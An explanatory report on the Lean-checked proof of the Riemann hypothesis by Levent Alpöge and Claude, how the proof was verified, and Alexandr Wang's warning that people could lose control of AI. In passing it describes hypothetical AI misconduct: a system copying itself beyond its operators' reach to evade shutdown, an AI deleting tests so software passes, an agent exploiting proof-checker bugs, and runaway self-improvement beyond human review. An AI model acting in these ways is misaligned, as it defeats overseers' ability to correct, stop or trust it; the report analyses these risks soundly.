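# The Riemann Hypothesis Proof and the Warnings That Humans Could Lose Control of AI

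## What was reported and what the words mean

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any number. The hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the true count can be from that estimate. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than a century and a half, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

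Within three days, news sites from the United States to India had reported the proof together with a warning that people could lose control of AI. The proof is about prime numbers, not AI, so it does not show that people cannot control AI systems. People who give the warning infer it from what the AI was able to do, and the dispute is over whether that inference is sound.

### From the proof to the headlines

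Alpöge released the proof on Friday, 20 November. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. On Saturday, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same day, Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that four separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo had finished without an error.

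On Sunday, 22 November, Alexandr Wang posted an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", on the social network X. Wang is chief AI officer of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He took the proof as a sign that AI far more capable than people is close, and warned that people might not keep control of it. The same day, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for AI laboratories to accept common limits. Decrypt, a technology and cryptocurrency news site, published its article on Monday, 23 November.

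Decrypt attributed the warning to "AI experts" in its headline but named only one, Wang, in its summary. The headline and summary therefore support the narrower claim that the head of AI at one company drew an alarming conclusion from a rival company's result.

Several researchers did give warnings in the months before the proof. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In November, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, went further. He predicted that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*.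 Mowshowitz published that on 18 November, two days before the proof came out, so Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano cannot have been reacting to it.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI had already announced in September that an unreleased model had produced a proof for another, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The argument was well under way when Wang's essay appeared.

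### How the story spread

Fortune, Newsweek and Euronews each framed Wang's essay differently. Fortune treated it partly as a business story. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, set the post against a week in which the Nasdaq share index lost its whole gain for the year, and noted that Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely because of AI. In Newsweek, Giella (2026) opened *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* with the prospect of humans losing control, then collected reactions from politicians and commentators. Euronews' *'We should not be okay with a handover of society to AI'* (2026) puts Wang's call to resist in its headline, ahead of the danger. Euronews also gave the piece a second title for sharing online, in which Claude "cracks" the problem and the safety warning comes from Meta,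 although Wang had posted the essay on his own account.

The outlets also differed on whether there was a proof. Lichtenberg called it a "claim" and pointed out that the $1 million stays unclaimed until mathematicians have read the argument. Giella wrote that nobody had checked Alpöge's work and presented Wang's conclusion as depending on verification. By then the Lean communities' certificate was two days old. Wang attached no such condition in the passage Lichtenberg quoted, where he described a discovery "that we have just witnessed". Part of the confusion probably comes from treating the checking of the proof and its written explanation as the same thing. Several programs had confirmed every step by Saturday, but Alpöge still had to give his colleagues a written account that a person could follow. Lichtenberg's remark about the prize concerns that account and is fair, but Giella's statement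 that nobody had checked the work was out of date.

News agencies carried the essay further, and some of its meaning changed. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), which appeared in Pakistan before noon on Monday, has "2027" in the headline where Wang had written of "the next year". That change is minor, but the article also turns a remark about human choices into a forecast. Wang had written that what people do over the next year would have great consequences, while the article opens with superintelligence itself arriving and changing humanity's future next year. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, kept closer to the original with a headline that calls the next year critical. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), supplied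 by the Indian agency ANI, also reported that, besides the proof, Wang had pointed to two years of progress in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Wang's post drew more than 8 million views in its first half day, according to a count by the technology site The Next Web that Lichtenberg cited. Coxon's resignation post in September had drawn over 110 million by the time Axios wrote about it. The figures cover different lengths of time, so they don't show which post spread faster, but they do suggest that the public had heard similar warnings before Wang's. Among those who replied to Wang, Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, listed earlier warnings from inside the industry and asked how many more it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, asked almost the same question. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief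 speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do all they could to keep the laboratories from handing control of humanity to superintelligent machines.

It is hard to know how much weight to give a warning from someone in Wang's position. He appears to be speaking against his employer's interest, which would ordinarily make him more believable. But when Hubinger spoke out in September, Axios noted, many people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate fear-based marketing, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Whether the warning is true depends instead on the argument for it, which relies on a few words that the news reports used loosely.

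### What the words mean

**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Giella's shorter definition, AI with intellect beyond human capability, leaves out breadth, which matters because an AI can far exceed humans in just one field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) recalls that programs playing the board game Go went within about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Those programs were far better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Bensinger and colleagues, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction, reserve the word for AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Such an AI would outdo the best mathematicians,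 engineers, negotiators and generals. The Riemann proof is evidence about mathematics, where Claude worked with an expert who chose the problem and guided the early approach. Wang's claim that superintelligence is arriving is about where AI is heading.

**Recursive self-improvement** means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described it as each generation of AI building the next. For example, suppose a model discovers a more efficient way to train models. Its makers use the method to train a more capable successor, which finds a better method than the first model could have found. "Recursive" refers to this loop. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Axios reported that this raised unresolved safety questions about systems that can help build their own successors.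 But an intern works on tasks that somebody else has set, and the loop is complete only to the extent that AI also chooses the questions, judges the results and decides what to try next.

How fast the loop would run and whether people could interrupt it are further questions. Wang's sentence about losing control concerned "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, but every headline quoted here omits that qualification. The omission makes a reason for constraints read like a prediction that people will lose control.

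**Loss of control** is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. For example, a company might order a system to shut down and find that the system has copied itself to computers the company cannot reach. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank causes harm, but this is not loss of control, because the criminal is still directing the AI and can stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Giella described, would require developers to keep a working way to suspend their systems in an emergency.

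**Alignment** is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. If a programmer asks an AI to make a failing piece of software pass its tests, the AI might delete the tests. That meets the request as worded but defeats its purpose. It may also take considerable skill, so making a system more capable does not by itself make it aligned. Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they regard such a system as lethally dangerous.

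Alignment and control are easy to confuse because each can make up for a lack of the other. If people can reliably stop a badly aligned system, its faults are a nuisance they can repair. A system whose aims match people's may do no harm even if nobody can stop it, though everyone would then be relying on its makers having got those aims right. The serious danger is having neither alignment nor control. Hubinger's complaint in September was about control. According to Axios, he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

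### Losing control suddenly and giving it up slowly

People who speak of losing control may mean either of two different processes. One happens suddenly, when a system resists an order or escapes the computers it runs on, and its operators discover that they cannot stop it. Most films on the subject show this, and Christiano's talk of a takeover within months suggests a similar timescale.

The other process is slow and doesn't require any system to disobey. A company might let AI draft its purchase orders, later let it approve the small ones, and eventually let it run purchasing altogether. After some years, the staff who understood the work would have left. The managers could still switch the system off, but they wouldn't, because the company would stop working. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, observed that some of this is already ordinary, since anyone who uses an AI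 coding tool is letting it make decisions. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who writes as roon and thinks that embracing advanced AI has been the best predictor of success for organizations in recent decades. If roon is right, competition favors the companies that delegate most, so keeping people in charge would put a company at a disadvantage.

Some people would choose to give up control. In *AI*, a newsletter essay published on the day of the proof, Parekh (2026) explained "handoverism", a new Silicon Valley word for the belief that humanity will or should pass control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. Teslo had written on 11 November about an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. He did not prefer this outcome, but he feared extinction more. This debate had begun independently of the Riemann hypothesis, and Wang took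 a side in it on 22 November when he rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

Sudden loss of control and slow ceding of control require different evidence. Testing whether a system obeys a shutdown order helps assess the risk of sudden loss, but is little help in assessing slow ceding, where the systems obey and people gradually stop giving orders. Claude's proof, which few people yet understand, has some bearing on both because it shows an AI working past the point where its human partner could follow in detail, and may well lead mathematicians to hand over more of their work.

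There are four views of what the proof means. Wang believes it shows that superintelligence is approaching and that people could lose control, though he insists they can still choose another path. OpenAI wants AI laboratories to agree on common limits. A third group, with allies in Congress such as Ansari, wants a legal ban on superintelligence. Sceptics reply that a proof in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, has little to do with whether people can control AI. They disagree about three questions: whether skill at proofs carries over to work that no program can check, whether AI can take over the research that produces better AI, and whether people can supervise systems whose reasoning they do not understand.

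## How the Riemann hypothesis was proved and checked

### Counting primes and locating zeros

Nobody has a simple rule for finding the next prime, but mathematicians can predict how common primes are on average. Near a large number t, about one whole number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 near 1,000,000 is prime. Adding up this frequency from the small numbers to x gives the logarithmic integral, li(x), the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x.

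There are 78,498 primes below 1,000,000. The estimate is 78,628, which is too high by 130, or less than 0.2%. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get. In 1976, the American mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error at any x from 2,657 upward is smaller than √x × ln x ÷ (8π).

| Up to | Primes | Estimate | Error | Limit if the hypothesis is true |
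|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | about 550 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 | about 26,000 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 | about 1,100,000 |

These errors are well inside the limit, but no table can cover every number. Riemann's way of dealing with all of them at once was the zeta function. For any s greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

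ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one simple factor for each prime gives the same value, which is why mathematicians can use a sum over all whole numbers to study primes.

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it can be drawn as a point on a plane, with the real part measured from left to right. The zeros of the function are the points where its value is 0. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial, because they are easy to find and barely affect the primes. All the others are in the "critical strip", where the real part is between 0 and 1. The critical line is the vertical line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. ProofWiki's *Riemann Hypothesis* gives the popular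 wording of the hypothesis, which is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on this line.

Their position matters because Riemann also found an exact formula for the number of primes, which starts from a smooth estimate and adds a wave for each zero. If a zero has real part β, its wave grows roughly like x to the power β. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, one on each side, so one of the two would have a real part above 1/2, and its wave would eventually outgrow those from zeros on the line. If that real part were 3/4, for example, the comparison at x equal to a trillion would be between x to the power 3/4, which is a billion, and x to the power 1/2, which is a million. The claim about zeros is therefore equivalent to the claim about the error in the prime count, and Subwiki's *Riemann hypothesis* lists both.

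Before 2026, computers had located more than 12 trillion zeros, all of them on the line. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had proved hundreds of results that begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results are now proved without that assumption. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

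### Claude's attempt in August

Claude had already tried to prove the hypothesis in the summer and failed. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are instances of the model working on separate parts of a task. Two developed the main ideas, 13 others contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas but found none. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write a paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

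The paper answered a smaller question, which was how many of the nontrivial zeros must be on the critical line. Over several decades, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them are. Claude raised that figure to 67.2%, mainly by combining work that people had done separately. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying how the zeros are spaced, but he had to assume that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh later made the methods work without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Claude built a single expression in which zeros on the line contribute positive terms and zeros off it contribute negative ones, then used two averages of that expression to work out how many zeros must be on the line. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied the argument,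 and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper.

Even a figure of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave exceptions. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers, or 0.1%, are perfect squares, and the share falls toward zero as the numbers get larger. In that sense 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, yet there are infinitely many squares. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* therefore said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

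Both were probably right about the techniques, since the November proof took another route. But few people expected any route to succeed so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in the 2040s as late as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. He cautioned that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

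### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The timeline that Alpöge published with the proof begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November. The work at Anthropic started from this rival company's result, in which Alpöge recognized a weak form of a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov had devised in 1969.

Stepanov was working on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where the problem is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. André Weil had proved that counterpart in the 1940s, and Stepanov found a simpler argument for many cases. He built a polynomial that has every solution he wanted to count as a repeated root, in the way that (x − 3)² has 3 as a root twice. This repetition, called multiplicity, tightens the limit on the number of solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has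 at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

To test whether a root repeats, mathematicians differentiate the polynomial and see whether the result is also zero at that point. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated this way, so Stepanov's argument had no obvious version for ordinary primes. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which does the job of one extra repetition. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetrical function, into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for primes up to X, which means 1,000 lifts for primes up to 1,000,000. Claude astonished Alpöge dozens of times, and he chose this suggestion as enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

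Alpöge did most of his own part before that. In the statement Mowshowitz quoted, he said he had been working toward combining two very different ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and had guided the work to the matching situation in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He had little command of the more advanced automorphic forms the argument turned out to need. For those parts of the timeline, he paraphrased a summary by Claude and warned that it might make no sense.

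By this account, Alpöge saw which analogy to pursue, and Claude did most of the technical work that turned it into a proof. The account comes from one participant, and it is hard to say which way it might be slanted, because he benefits from being credited himself and his employer benefits if Claude is.

The human guidance seems to have mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta* article by Konstantin Kakaes that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Claude's failure in August, when a non-mathematician was in charge, is also evidence that guidance mattered, but it is weak because Alpöge also had OpenAI's October result to build on and may have been using a better model.

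### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. This short example shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) :
    2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b) for any whole numbers a and b. The proof, which comes after the word "by", is a single instruction to rewrite the right-hand side with the rule for multiplying out brackets, which is already in Lean's library. Both sides are then identical, and Lean accepts the theorem. If somebody changed the 2 before the bracket to a 3, the two sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

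Long proofs work the same way. Each theorem uses earlier theorems, and the chain ends at a few basic axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Other parts of Lean may help write a proof, but a small program called the kernel has to approve every step before the theorem counts as proved. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the kernel as the component that users have to trust.

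The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He wrote a line of Lean that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement he wrote is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

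A more serious danger is that the Lean code correctly proves something easier than the advertised theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought it did.

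Definitions need the same care. Lean's website defines a prime as a number larger than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself. Without the words "larger than 1", the number 1 would count as prime, and every later theorem about primes would be about a slightly different set of numbers. People also have to check for added assumptions, because Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom. A cheat could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who checks that list can easily catch this trick.

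The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state in Lean. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. Other famous problems are much harder to state. According to Buzzard, a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

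### The checks on the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof using the four tests in Buzzard's post, which had appeared eight days before Alpöge released the proof. They checked whether the theorem was stated correctly, whether the code compiled, whether it proved the theorem as stated, and whether the proof was valid or exploited a fault in Lean.

Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement. To check that Alpöge's code proved exactly that, the communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with his theorem. The Lean community blog reported that both found a match. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The export records only logical steps and contains no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with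 the checkers.

Rubinstein had all 175,187 files searched for anything that might introduce a hidden assumption, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran nanoda, an independently written checker, on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results rely on, and it reported no errors.

A possible fault in Lean was a real concern. In August, Lean's developers had published two reports on bugs in the kernel, one of which could have let a false proof through. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. Some people feared that an AI told to prove a theorem would look for a bug instead. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but he thought the bugs themselves made a better checker necessary.

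The result was con-leche, a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A second version, con-ron, uses the same method but is written in Rust, in case the software that runs con-leche has a bug. Both accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers from outside contributors.

Claude wrote con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, so one of the programs that approved Claude's proof was Claude's own work. That is awkward, but the verdict does not depend on con-leche alone. The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, and the official kernel and nanoda each accepted the Riemann proof separately. An error would have to get past all of these programs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who rebuilt the proof on his own computer, put the chance that anything was wrong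 at "approximately zero", according to *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026).

Newsweek's article on Monday missed all of these checks, while other articles that day were merely too cautious. TechSpot's headline was *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), and Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still used "claimed", though it described the checks and said its information was as of Sunday morning. Better information was easy to find by then. On Sunday, Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) had relayed both the certificate and a Guardian report that experts said the claim checked out.

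A much shorter proof followed on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote the code in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The theorems are identical to Alpöge's. The next day, Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels in a five-hour run, and all six accepted it. Sutherland's separate checks gave the same result.

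### A proof too long to read

The original 17 million lines are likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The nearest comparison is another of Claude's proofs. Anthropic reported that earlier in 2026 Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile that proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Few people own a computer that can check a proof of this size, even though anyone is free to try.

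Part of the length comes from how much mathematics the argument uses. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Kakaes quoted, said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathlib contains only some of this, and Alpöge's code doesn't directly rely on any other library, so it had to include proofs of the rest.

Alpöge released only the Lean code for the proof, not an ordinary paper. He joked that he had amused himself by generating a written version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take about 17 months. Claude called it a "book", and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge thought publishing this version would be inappropriate. He said he would work to understand the argument and write it up properly, and he expected others to simplify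 it a great deal.

Rubinstein has made the first substantial attempt to explain the proof. His working guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. It covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from one main inequality and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The inequality sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes and their powers. An upper limit can be enough because a zero off the line would make the count of primes too high at some sizes and too low at others, so ruling out the excess rules out the zero. The guide reduces the inequality to 13 simpler hypotheses and works through the simplest case in full, but it proves none of the hypotheses outright and so does not prove the inequality. It shows mathematicians how the argument is organized, but they still have to rely on the Lean code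 for the hardest parts.

On the day Claude's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. People could read Masullo's draft, but within hours readers using AI models had reported problems, according to Torres, and Masullo says it is far from ready. Claude's proof is correct but hard to understand, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years. Sernau's version suggests that the code can be shortened quickly, although 76,000 lines of Lean are still not an explanation. Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth before people understand it.

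### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognized the proof, as Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) pointed out on 25 November. This does not cast doubt on the proof's correctness. Before the institute considers an award, its rules require a solution to appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent outlet. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result.

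Code on a personal website does not meet the publication rule, no matter how many programs have checked it. Alpöge or somebody else will first have to write a paper that a journal's referees can assess. If a journal published one at the end of 2027, the institute could not award the $1 million before the end of 2029.

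## Alexandr Wang's case that people could lose control

Alexandr Wang's essay is mostly about what the proof means for AI in general. His job is to build the technology he was warning about.

Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, as Lichtenberg noted, and Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. He leads the company's Meta Superintelligence Labs division.

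Before he took the job, he wrote about the dangers in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published earlier in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They proposed that rival states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Mowshowitz explained in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that states might go that far because superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't building it, whether or not it endangers humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy* was mainly about governments, while the November essay is addressed to the AI industry.

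### The argument in six steps

Wang wrote for readers of a social network and did not number his premises. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is among the hardest intellectual feats in history.
2. A lack of raw intelligence therefore no longer holds AI back.
3. What AI still needs in order to greatly surpass people in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".
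4. AI models will therefore automate AI research and improve themselves.
5. People could not keep control of self-improvement that ran without any constraints.
6. They could not keep control of a system 1,000 times more capable than people in every field either.

"Plumbing" here means the connections between a model and the things it has to work with. In a hospital, for example, an AI might need know-how, such as how the wards run their drug trials. It would need plumbing to give it access to patient records and laboratory equipment. It would also have to run a trial and wait to see whether the patients recovered.

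### What Wang offers in support

Wang uses comparisons to support his claim about how difficult the proof was, a claim most people will accept. According to The American Bazaar's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), he wrote that the proof dwarfs any human achievement in "sheer intellectual might" and that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem" by comparison.

Mowshowitz quoted a better reason for taking the proof seriously from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. There is therefore less reason to suspect that it simply turned out to be easy for machines, as a doubter could with the famous problems AI solved earlier.

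The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Wang because it shows how much work can remain once scientists understand a problem. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, accounted for about 4% of that, while more than 80% went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium. Most of the money therefore went to what Wang calls plumbing. If curing a disease is similar, most of the work could remain after an AI has supplied all the intelligence. That is only partly reassuring, because the Manhattan Project finished that work in about three years.

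Wang does support his claim that intelligence no longer holds AI back, citing AI's record over the past two years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports that he dated the change to December 2024, when models began to excel at the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest with 15 questions whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Less than two years later, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Wang added that models had nearly mastered coding.

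This progress is remarkably fast, but much of it comes from fields with clear feedback, where a contest answer can be marked right or wrong and a program can be tested. In the French blog post *« La superintelligence arrive »*, Sola (2026) objects that human activities can't all be ranked on a single scale of intellectual difficulty. A health policy has to work with people's bodies, institutions and values, which no proof checker can assess. An AI might be better at mathematics than any person and still misjudge whether a town will accept the closure of its hospital.

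Wang could reply that such an AI lacks know-how about the town, and that know-how is already on his list of what remains, but this would make his claim hard to test. Whenever an AI failed outside mathematics, somebody could blame a lack of know-how, plumbing or experiments, so no failure would count as a lack of intelligence. Wang asserts that these are the only gaps left but does not show it, and he does not estimate how long they would take to close.

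Wang bases his case that AI will automate AI research on the claim, reported by Kanchwala, that such research is far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. He is more confident than his premises allow, because he thinks the technical problems of making AI more capable are "likely solved" but says that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research".

Even if Wang is right that models are intelligent enough to do AI research, they may still be unable to do all of it. He lists experimentation among the remaining gaps, and AI research consists largely of experiments. Suppose it takes a month and thousands of chips to test a new training method. A laboratory can run several tests at once, but if each test depends on the result of the last, it can complete only 12 a year, however intelligent the researcher is. Sola makes a similar point about energy, chips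 and money, and concludes that nobody has demonstrated an unlimited loop of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky reached the same worry without ranking problems by difficulty. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Presumably he meant that a laboratory can measure whether a new model outperforms the old one. Wang's reasoning implies that AI should soon excel in nearly every field, while Yudkowsky's covers only fields with a reliable test. AI research may be one of them, which would be enough to start the loop.

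Yudkowsky also used a nuclear comparison, likening the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so the stockpile would not be immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce something that was. This comparison describes the danger more precisely than Wang's homework problem does, because it separates what AI has already done from what the same methods might do next. But it works only if skill at proofs carries over to AI research, just as the process that enriches uranium to 15% can also enrich it to 90%.

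### Two separate ways to lose control

Wang bases the warning itself on what he can imagine, and the two sentences that Giella quoted in full contain no evidence for it. He finds it "hard to imagine" people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, and "equally hard" to imagine them controlling a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

In Kanchwala's account, the reason is that nearly every field could advance faster than people can understand or monitor. If an AI did research 1,000 times as fast as a person, a reviewer who checked once a day would find nearly three years' worth of human work. But "1000x smarter" could mean something other than speed. The figure has no unit, so it is best read as "vastly smarter".

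The two sentences describe different dangers. Runaway self-improvement moves too fast for people to follow, and it can start with AI systems that are not far superior to people. For example, a laboratory might let its models redesign the next model every night while the staff approve changes they no longer have time to read. The staff could then lose control even if the models were only slightly better at engineering.

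A vastly superior system would be dangerous however it came about. Wang's sentence would still apply if human engineers built the system over 50 years, with a careful review at every stage. People who are sure that AI will never automate its own research therefore have an answer to the danger of runaway self-improvement, but they still have to explain how anyone would control the system those engineers built.

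Neither danger depends on the Riemann hypothesis proof, which matters to Wang's argument mainly because it makes his timing more believable. If AI could automate AI research, the worry about self-improvement would apply even if Claude had never proved a theorem. Showing that the comparison with the atomic bomb is poor would weaken Wang's case that these dangers are close, but it would not show that people could control such systems.

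The two dangers also call for different remedies. Wang's sentence about self-improvement concerns the "fully unconstrained" kind, so constraints might deal with that danger. A laboratory could require human approval for each new model, or limit the computing power its models can use to research their successors. His sentence about a vastly superior system has no such qualification. Taken literally, it implies that nobody should build one, at least until there is a way to control it. Wang, who heads a superintelligence laboratory, does not draw that conclusion in the passages that Kanchwala and Giella report.

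### Why Wang thinks people can still choose

The headlines mostly left out the more hopeful part of the essay. Wang complained of "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", the view that artificial superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. He called progress on safety, alignment and security extremely urgent, but thought the industry also had to consider "the future we want and how we get there", as quoted by The New Indian Express.

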